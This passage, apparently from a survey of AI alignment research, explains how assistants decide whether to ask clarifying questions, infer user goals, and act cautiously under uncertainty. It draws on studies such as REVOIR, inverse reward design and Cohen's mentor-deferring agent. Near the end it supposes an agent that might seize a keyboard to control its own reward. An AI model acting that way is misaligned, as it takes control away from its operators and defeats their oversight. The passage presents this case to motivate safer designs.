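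The result also depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, takes only the closed box. Suppose the predictor offers a free look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. The evidential decision theorist refuses, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, which is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms shows that the proof still holds in causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes.

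Even an agent that meets every condition would never act if it always accepted free information and more was always available. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole strategy of inquiry, including the chance that the inquiry never ends, and not only each step.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

An agent can calculate the value of information only if it can list its user's possible objectives and the results of each action. For a narrow service, a designer can reduce the calculation to two numbers. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see a calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user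 to edit. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

Each of the three responses has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. Suppose the values are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
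| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the service, acting is worth p on average, asking is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The system should choose the option with the highest value, which means doing nothing when p is below 20%, asking when it is between 20% and 80%, and acting when it is above 80%. Horvitz's two thresholds are the values of p where the best choice changes. Once a designer has calculated them, the system only has to compare its estimate of p with them. LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly.

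The threshold between asking and acting is x / (x + y), where x is how much better asking is than acting when the user does not want the service, and y is how much better acting is than asking when the user does. In the example, x is 0.8 and y is 0.2, so the threshold is 80%. If the user can easily dismiss an unwanted appointment, so that acting by mistake is worth 0.5, x falls to 0.3 and the threshold falls to 60%. Horvitz suggests that a larger screen could have this effect because the appointment would be less likely to cover what the user is looking at.

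Questions are also less valuable when the user is busy. If asking is worth 0.6 instead of 0.8, the system should ask only when p is between 40% and 60%. If asking is worth less than 0.5, the system should never ask, and should act only when p is above 50%. Timing matters too. Horvitz's team found that people spent longer on longer messages before they were ready to accept help, although the delay levelled off, and LookOut timed its offers accordingly. If the user didn't reply to its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

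LookOut could also reduce the risk of a wrong guess by doing less. When it could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant day, week or month instead of proposing an appointment. The user could continue from there and had nothing to undo if the guess was slightly off. The unsent draft in the example of the two Bills works the same way.

A fixed confidence threshold is right only when the possible harms and benefits stay the same, but many AI agents follow a rule such as "ask until 90% sure" in every situation. Tang and colleagues show that a single threshold is guaranteed to be best only if the advantage of intervening rises steadily with the probability and the other features of the action stay the same. An agent that is 90% sure which of two people named Bill to write to should send a lunch invitation without asking, but ask before sending a confidential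 message.

Dong and colleagues tested fixed rules for when to stop asking questions in guessing games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could ask yes-or-no questions before naming an animal or diagnosing a patient. A correct diagnosis scored 10 and a correct animal scored 1. When the penalty per question was 0.01 or 0.02, the best rule was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. At a penalty of 0.10, the best rule was to stop at 50% confidence, and at 0.20 it was to ask nothing.

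The stakes mattered as well as the burden of asking. In a medical game that Dong and colleagues describe, an agent following the 90% rule stopped after nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while an agent that estimated the value of information asked several more and got it right. In the animal game, the agent that estimated the value of information stopped at 55% confidence and correctly guessed "alpaca", while the one following the 90% rule went on to question 17 and gave the same answer.

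These are two chosen examples, and estimating the value of information did not always score best. With Gemini, that method beat every fixed rule at the three lowest penalties per question, but it scored 1.38 against a fixed rule's 2.28 when the penalty was 0.10, and −0.96 against 0 when it was 0.20. A perfect calculation could not do worse than asking nothing, since asking nothing is one of its options, so the agent must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Christiano expects even a well-meaning assistant to make this sort of mistake about when to ask.

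### Uncertainty that is not worth removing

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Entropy is convenient because an agent can calculate it from probabilities alone, without estimating how good or bad each outcome would be for the user.

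Information gain ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure which Bill should get the message, and has no idea whether the user would prefer to sign it "Best wishes" or "Kind regards". Asking about the recipient would remove 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and asking about the ending would remove 1 bit. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the ending first, even though the wrong ending would do almost no harm and the wrong recipient would mean a loss of 100.

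The value of information can also stay the same when the answer removes more uncertainty. With no draft available, knowing the right Bill is worth 10 whether the assistant starts out 50% or 80% sure, because in either case it would otherwise do nothing.

A designer can reduce the problem by measuring only uncertainty about the final response. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that gathers answers to a user's query from several language models, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question and chooses the question that reduces this entropy most. A question that would leave the distribution of answers unchanged scores zero, so the method filters out some irrelevant questions. But the method gives a difference between two harmless answers the same weight as a difference between a safe answer and a dangerous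 one.

When all mistakes are about equally bad, choosing questions by information gain may be good enough, and it avoids the difficulty of putting a value on each outcome. But because information gain ignores task reward, it works less well for deciding when to stop asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* reports experiments in which an agent guided by information gain kept asking questions without giving better answers.

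### Whether people ask in this way

Until recently, few researchers had studied how people decide whether to ask what someone meant. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are uncertain and when acting without an answer has serious drawbacks. They also predicted that these factors would interact, with uncertainty mattering most when a mistake would have serious consequences or avoiding one without asking would take a lot of effort. This follows from value of information, since an answer is worth little if an easy response will do well on every interpretation.

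In the first experiment, 125 people in the US and UK read short scenes, such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks were available. The bar had either four drinks or eight, divided equally between two categories such as cocktails and soft drinks. Some scenes indicated that customers almost always wanted one category, and others that both were equally popular. Participants could list every drink, list only one category, or ask what the customer was looking for. Each person saw all four combinations of uncertainty and number of drinks.

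When there were eight drinks, participants asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. The estimated effect was 1.58 on a log-odds scale, where 0 means no effect, with a 95% credible interval from 0.75 to 2.48. When there were four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked (−0.21, with an interval from −0.99 to 0.58). Instead, unsure participants listed all four drinks more often. A full list is safe whatever the customer wants, and people used it instead of a question when it was short.

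Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best immediate response is, on average, than the response a fully informed person would choose. This equals the value of a perfectly reliable answer. In their model, a list of the right category is worth 1, a list of the wrong category 0, and a full list 1 minus the effort of giving it. By fitting the model to the participants' choices, they estimated that effort at about 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four. They estimated the chance that the customer wanted the less likely category at 49% in the uncertain scenes and 17% in the others.

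With these estimates, the best response to an uncertain scene with eight drinks is the full list, with an expected regret of 0.32. If the customer's preference is fairly clear, the bartender can list just the more likely category, and the expected regret falls to 0.17. With four drinks, the full list is the best response in both cases, with an expected regret of 0.11. Uncertainty therefore changes the value of asking only when there are many drinks, which matches what the participants did. Versions of the model that left out either cost or uncertainty fitted the data much worse. The full model still missed some patterns, such as a tendency to choose whichever category the scene mentioned last.

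The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. It had 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet would do little harm, but in a high-stakes scene, a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act, ask for clarification or respond in some other way.

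Their ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two possible actions instead of one, but did not rise further when there were three. They were also about 4 points higher when a mistake would be serious. The evidence that these two factors interacted is weak. Going from one possible action to two raised the rating by 18.6 points when mistakes were minor and by 21.2 points when they were serious, and the credible intervals overlap widely. Tsvilodub and colleagues write that both experiments supported the predicted interaction, but only the first shows it clearly.

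Value of information alone also doesn't easily explain why participants didn't favor asking more with three possible actions than with two. A random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, so an answer should be worth more with three. The participants may have followed something closer to a simple rule of asking whenever the instruction was unclear. But ratings for acting directly kept falling, by about 26 points from one possible action to two and by 8 more from two to three. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first use a rough threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the possible actions.

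Neither experiment varied the drawbacks of asking. The friend in the kitchen was always free to answer, so the results don't show how much people hold back when a question would be a nuisance or make them look incompetent. Participants also chose from fixed lists in imaginary scenes, so they faced no real consequences for a broken door.

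## Assistants that calculate whether to ask

The value-of-information rule needs possible objectives, probabilities and payoffs, which nobody can write down in advance for every request a person might type. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues describe REVOIR, an assistant that gets all of them from a language model.

### How REVOIR decides

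When a user asks REVOIR an ambiguous question, it goes through five steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean, each of which would call for a different answer.
2. The model scores each of these from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
3. The model writes an answer and grades how well it would serve the user under each interpretation. The average grade, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
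4. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it plays the part of a user with each of the five intentions and replies. REVOIR then updates its probabilities, writes a new answer and grades it. The average grade, minus the trouble to the user, is the value of asking that question.
5. If the best question is worth more than acting now, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise, it gives its answer.

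Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and REVOIR gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.7 and the 1994 remake 0.3. Naming only the 1947 actor might score 0.9 if the user meant that film and 0 if not, for an average of 0.63. Asking which film the user means raises the expected score to 0.9, so REVOIR should ask unless the trouble to the user outweighs the gain of 0.27.

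REVOIR measures the user's trouble by counting the words they read and write. The user sets one allowance for each message they read and another for each message they write, such as 100 and 50 words. A message within its allowance has no penalty, and one twice as long as its allowance has a penalty of 1, equal to the value of a perfect answer. At these settings an ordinary question has no penalty, so the calculation ignores the annoyance of being interrupted.

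A user who gets the wrong answer may also correct the assistant, which then learns what the user meant. Earlier methods generally assumed that the conversation ended when the assistant answered. When the user can reply, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation, which is 0.3 in the film example.

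Suppose that having to write a reply or a correction lowers the value to the user by 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and answering at once is worth 0.63 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.87. Answering is better because the user has to write something every time the assistant asks, but only 30% of the time when it answers first. This calculation gives a rejected answer a value of 0, which is reasonable for film trivia. If the assistant were about to delete files, a mistake would need a negative value, because a correction would come too late.

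### Tests on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each thing the user might have meant. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, while in the other, the user could correct that answer up to five times.

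They compared REVOIR with several simpler methods. One chose questions by information gain, and another asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed threshold. A third, ReAct, is a common design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step and decides for itself whether to ask. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested, with allowances of 200 and 100 words for the two methods that use them.

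| Method | Questions, answer final | Correctness | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 | 1.25 | 0.577 |
| Fixed threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. This also reduced the total number of questions and corrections at most settings, but with the smallest allowances the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

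The gains in correctness were small. When answers were final, ReAct did about as well as REVOIR and asked about as many questions, but it processed roughly 2,600 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, compared with 16,800 for REVOIR. Larger allowances increased REVOIR's questions from 1.9 to 5.6 but its correctness only from 0.537 to 0.553. There was little room for improvement, since a model that was shown the right answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619.

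The calculation was more useful with larger models. When answers were final, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-5.4-mini was more accurate than every version of ReAct, which asked very few questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty alone were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

More reasoning did not make the ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. With GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning level set anywhere above "low", ReAct asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether the user could help.

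With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The grading did not penalise length or irrelevant interpretations, so it probably overstated how helpful such lists are. But like the bartender who lists all four drinks, an assistant that can briefly cover every interpretation has little reason to ask.

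### Tests in a simulated kitchen

The second test, ADAPT, uses cooking tasks in a simulated home with more than 230 objects. An assistant might have to make an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk and likes drinks served first, without knowing these preferences at the start. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the finished meal satisfies. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B for users whose preferences the assistants had not seen before:

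| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The examples REVOIR reads before it starts are other users' preferences. When they included the user's own, its score rose to 58.8%, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned model on users it had been trained on. REVOIR therefore satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of users' preferences than the fine-tuned model did, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

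The value-of-information rule accounts for only part of this. REVOIR's best versions estimate a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, which allows for 65,536 combinations. Other versions keep six complete profiles and estimate how likely each one is. Without examples, these versions satisfied 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, no more than ReAct, and asked about as many questions. The rule seems to help only when the assistant represents the user's possible preferences well.

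Language models played the users in both tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked one of these simulated users by having nine people judge whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but only 8 of the 18 times it rejected an answer. In six cases they accepted an answer that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may correct an assistant less often than REVOIR predicts, partly because they don't notice its mistakes.

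REVOIR handled inattentive users better. The researchers made the simulated user reply "Just go with your best guess" or something similar 20% of the time, without telling REVOIR to expect it. REVOIR was still the most accurate method when answers were final.

Like most practical methods, REVOIR looks only one question ahead. In the kitchen, it also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. This was a disadvantage, since the other assistants could ask about a preference when it came up.

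### Stakes and fixed lists

Dong and colleagues had tested a more restricted version of the same idea in January 2026. Their assistant chooses from a fixed list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases, and asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. These limits make the calculation easier because the assistant can consider every possible answer. But somebody has to supply the list, whereas REVOIR generates its own.

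The guessing games show how the assistant responds to stakes, because a correct diagnosis earns a higher reward than a correct animal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the assistant identified only 28% of the animals, compared with 40% for a rule of always asking 15 questions. But it got 55% of the diagnoses right with fewer than eight questions on average, compared with 30% for a rule of always asking ten. Since it got more diagnoses right with fewer questions, it must have chosen better questions as well as a better time to stop.

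With GPT-4.1, the best fixed rule at that penalty was to ask 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each patient. It scored 14.40 over ten animal games and one diagnosis, slightly more than the value-of-information method's 14.14. When the penalty rose to 0.05, the same rule scored 6.00 and the value-of-information method scored 9.07. A designer who knew about the higher penalty could have switched to ten questions in both games and scored 8.30. Much of the value-of-information method's advantage is that nobody has to find a new rule whenever the penalty changes.

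Results were mixed on more practical tasks. In one task, the assistant saw a traveller's five earlier choices of flight and had to pick the best of three new ones. With GPT-4.1 and the lower penalty, the value-of-information method scored 0.35 with about 1.5 questions, while asking the best fixed number of questions scored 0.32. In an online shop where the researchers had removed details from customers' requests, the value-of-information method did no better than a well-chosen confidence threshold.

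The assistant's probabilities also have to be realistic. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. The calculation is therefore least reliable in the disease game, where mistakes matter most.

### Goals that take shape in conversation

These assistants look for an intention that the user already has. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a paper on helping users work out what they want, points out that people have not always formed one. Someone who asks for help with a birthday cake may decide on the flavour only when the assistant asks about it.

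*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assistance game's single hidden objective with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and then add "no dairy". The assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

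A method called GOOD uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each exchange and remove those that no longer fit. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. If a set has α points for wins and β for losses, GOOD estimates its strength as α / (α + β). It acts on sets with high estimated strength and low estimated variance, and tells the model which sets are still doubtful so that the model can ask about them. GOOD maintains the list of possible goals needed to calculate whether a question is worth asking, but it does not do that calculation.

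Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs identified it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method was right only about 27% to 37% of the time. REVOIR could have the same problem, because an assistant cannot choose the right interpretation if it never generates it.

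In grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a modest extra cost. Language models simulated the users and graded the results. In a small check, human graders mostly ranked the methods in the same order.

### Asking while the work continues

An assistant can keep working after it asks a question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that value-of-information theories predict that a question's timing matters, but that earlier work had not measured this. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analyse the timing mathematically for several agents that share one person's attention. For example, one coding agent may need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

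In each period, an agent can search its records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

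q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. As the chances fall, asking becomes more attractive.

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner. If a reply takes an hour and the agent has an hour of unrelated work, asking at the start causes no delay, but asking after that work means waiting an hour. The best time to ask therefore depends on more than how uncertain the agent is.

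The agents also cannot rank their questions separately, because the best one to answer first depends on what else is waiting. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask, and came within 0.07% of the best possible result. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent cannot finish without the missing information. It therefore leaves out REVOIR's central choice, whether to ask or act on a guess.

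### Learning without asking

An assistant can also learn the objective by working alongside a person. In the Minecraft game designed by Laidlaw and colleagues, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but it cannot ask questions. Both players earn 1 point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each mistake. If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the points alone justify placing the block only if the assistant is more than 50% sure.

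In this game, an assistant trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Even after the researchers adjusted the training, it built only about 7% of the house.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search for the sequences of actions with the best expected score. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

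Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

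This shows that an assistant can learn a complicated objective from what a person does anyway. The approach works well in this game because the person's building reveals the plan and a misplaced block is easy to remove. The assistant can also start with jobs that require little knowledge of the house, such as digging the foundation. It needs much more specific information for the final decorations, where a question might prevent several wrong guesses. The game does not allow questions, so the study cannot show how much they would have helped.

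Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with messages as the actions and a model playing the user. An assistant rewarded at the end of a long conversation would have a reason to ask questions along the way. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated user was. In Minecraft, the assistants trained with near-perfect simulated builders did worst when paired with other builders. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that a conversational assistant trained with a role-playing model may likewise fail to help real people.

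## Acting cautiously while the objective is unclear

An agent that is unsure what people value can often do its task without finding out. A robot carrying a cup across a room doesn't need to know whether a vase on the floor is precious if it can go around the vase. One view is that an unsure agent should do only what the task needs and leave everything else as it is. Russell expects this "minimally invasive" behaviour from a robot in an assistance game. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that a robot with no knowledge of human preferences would still take "empowering" actions, which give people more options. For example, clearing snow from a path lets the people in the house choose whether to go out.

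### What people have left intact

Leaving things alone is a sensible default because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the same point with a pristine carpet, which a robot should stay off because people have evidently avoided walking on it.

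The robot considers every history of Alice's movements that could have led to the room's current state, and calculates how probable those histories are under each candidate objective. Suppose it initially thinks Alice is as likely to care about the vase as not, and that each crossing has a 50% chance of breaking the vase if she doesn't care and no chance if she does. After three crossings, the probability of an intact vase is 1 if she cares and ⅛ if she doesn't, so seeing it intact raises the robot's probability that she cares from ½ to 8/9.

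Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds. One agent took its reward literally, one was penalized for any change from the starting state, and one was penalized for making states harder to reach.

| Test | Literal reward | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost states | Inference from the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
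| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no instruction to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Put a new battery in the train, with no instruction to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The agent that penalised any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery test, both penalties discouraged the agent from using a battery, so the train ran out of power. The agent that used inference saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted it to run. It could therefore distinguish harmful side effects from welcome ones, which an agent that penalises change in general cannot do.

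The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did. The robot gave the vase almost no weight and walked straight through it.

These robots were also given an exact model of their world and told which of its features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced much of this built-in knowledge with trained neural networks. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of an expert performing it.

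### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful

The robot had no evidence that breaking the distant vase was acceptable. It broke the vase because it estimated the vase's value at close to zero and a detour would have taken longer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem when the designer has written a reward function but has not thought of everything.

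Their designer, also called Alice, wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. The robot then meets lava, which the reward function does not penalise. Inverse reward design treats the function she wrote as evidence of what she wants, and assumes only that it leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. In symbols,

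P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, w* is the set she really wants, and φ(ξ) counts the features along a route ξ that the robot would take on her test maps if it followed w̃. A higher β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. No route on those maps crosses lava, so the true weight on lava makes no difference to the probability. The robot therefore learns a good deal about dirt and grass and nothing about lava.

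This belief is correct, but it doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the gold is worth 10 and each step loses 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −20, 0 or 20.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
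| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises expected utility drives into the lava, exactly as if it were certain that lava was harmless. It could stop to ask Alice first, since a reliable answer would raise its average result from 6 to about 11.3. If she isn't available, a robot will take the detour only if it plans for the worst case or uses another decision rule that penalises uncertain results.

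In worst-case planning, the choice of action can depend on where each objective's scale has its zero, which is usually arbitrary. Maximizing expected utility doesn't have this technical flaw. Suppose action A scores 5 under one objective and 1 under another, while action B scores 2 under both. A worst-case planner picks B. Subtracting 10 from every score under the first objective doesn't change which action is better under it, but A now scores −5 and 1, B scores −8 and 2, and the planner picks A.

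Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards against a reference point. If the robot's starting position counts as zero under every objective, a very unsure robot will tend to stay there. In their tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour on Alice's test maps. Minimax regret avoids the problem because it compares each action with the best one under the same objective.

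With worst-case planning added, the robot avoided lava in the simple version of the test. When two sensors gave conflicting readings about which squares were the target, it went to a square on which both agreed. In a harder version, the robot saw only raw measurements and had no label for lava. It still avoided lava well if Alice's reward applied directly to the measurements, but did worse if software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to interpret her reward through behaviour planned on the sorted squares, which made it harder to discover what it was unsure about.

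A robot that plans for the worst would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how a system could choose them. In its example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it buys the $7 nonstop flight she wants, but she never notices that she has left out her dislike of overnight flights. The system then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice shows how much she would pay to avoid flying overnight. In tests with simulated users, an agent that learned from as few as five small questions like this made better choices in new situations than one that learned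 from a single reward function. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning to give the agent some protection against whatever it hasn't yet asked about.

### Between the average and the worst case

Planning for the single worst possibility can be too strict, because almost any action is terrible under some conceivable objective. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a method with an adjustable level of caution. The agent draws N reward functions from its beliefs, finds the k of them under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those k. The agent plans for the average if k equals N, and for something close to the worst case if k is 1 and N is large.

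The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The agent earned 1 for naming a digit correctly, nothing for a mistake, and 0.25 for choosing an eleventh action that amounted to asking for help. After training, it was shown pictures of clothes, for which no digit was correct. An ordinary network chose help for fewer than 2% of them, because it nearly always estimated a higher reward for some digit.

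The cautious agent used 2,000 networks trained on the same digits from different starting points. Their outputs were similar for digits but often differed for clothes. Suppose five networks assign values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0 to calling a boot a "5", and all five assign 0.25 to asking for help. An agent that goes by the average, 0.36, guesses, while an agent that plans for the lowest value, 0, asks for help.

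With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of a set of handwritten letters when it planned for each picture separately. The letters it tried to name mostly resembled digits, such as "o" and "s". It asked about only 2% of real digits, so it remained useful on the task it knew. When it planned for all the pictures at once, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters.

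Nobody told the agent which action was safe. In another version, some wrong guesses lost more than others, and help was sometimes unavailable. When it was unavailable, asking for it lost as much as the worst wrong guess, and the agent switched to guesses that would lose little if wrong. In a simple driving game, the agents had met obstacles only in the ditch beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the more cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

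But an agent has to learn this kind of caution. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, planning for bad cases no longer made the agent ask for help. It had too little data to learn that asking for help reliably brought a reward. The method also assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions and is unsure only how good those results are.

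### Handing over to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes an agent, designed by Cohen and Hutter, that combines pessimism with deference. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works and produces rewards. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, a number between 0 and 1, and judges each plan by the lowest reward any of those models predicts. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the agent selects the first two when β is 0.8 and the first three when β is 0.95.

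The agent then estimates how well a human mentor would do in its place. If that estimate beats the pessimistic estimate for its own best plan by more than a small random margin, it hands that step to the mentor. In an unfamiliar situation the agent's models disagree, so its worst case looks bad and it tends to hand over. It can therefore use disagreement among its models to recognise unfamiliar situations, without the measure of distance that the agents of Plaut and colleagues need.

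Cohen gives the example of an agent whose rewards may depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys somebody presses on a certain computer. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. An ordinary agent that found the second likely enough might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also took the first seriously would expect this to upset the operators, so it would do better to keep satisfying them.

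If one of its models is correct, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the rate at which it hands over to the mentor falls to 0. By setting β high enough, the designer can also make it as likely as they want that the agent will never be the first to directly cause a given kind of event. The designer doesn't have to define the event, which matters because nobody can list every possible disaster in advance. They need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event.

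But nobody could run this agent as described, because it considers far too many models. Cohen also doubts the agent would be useful if β were set high enough for people to be confident in its safety, since it might never learn to do much better than its mentor. In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah points out that the agent might defer to the mentor forever.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

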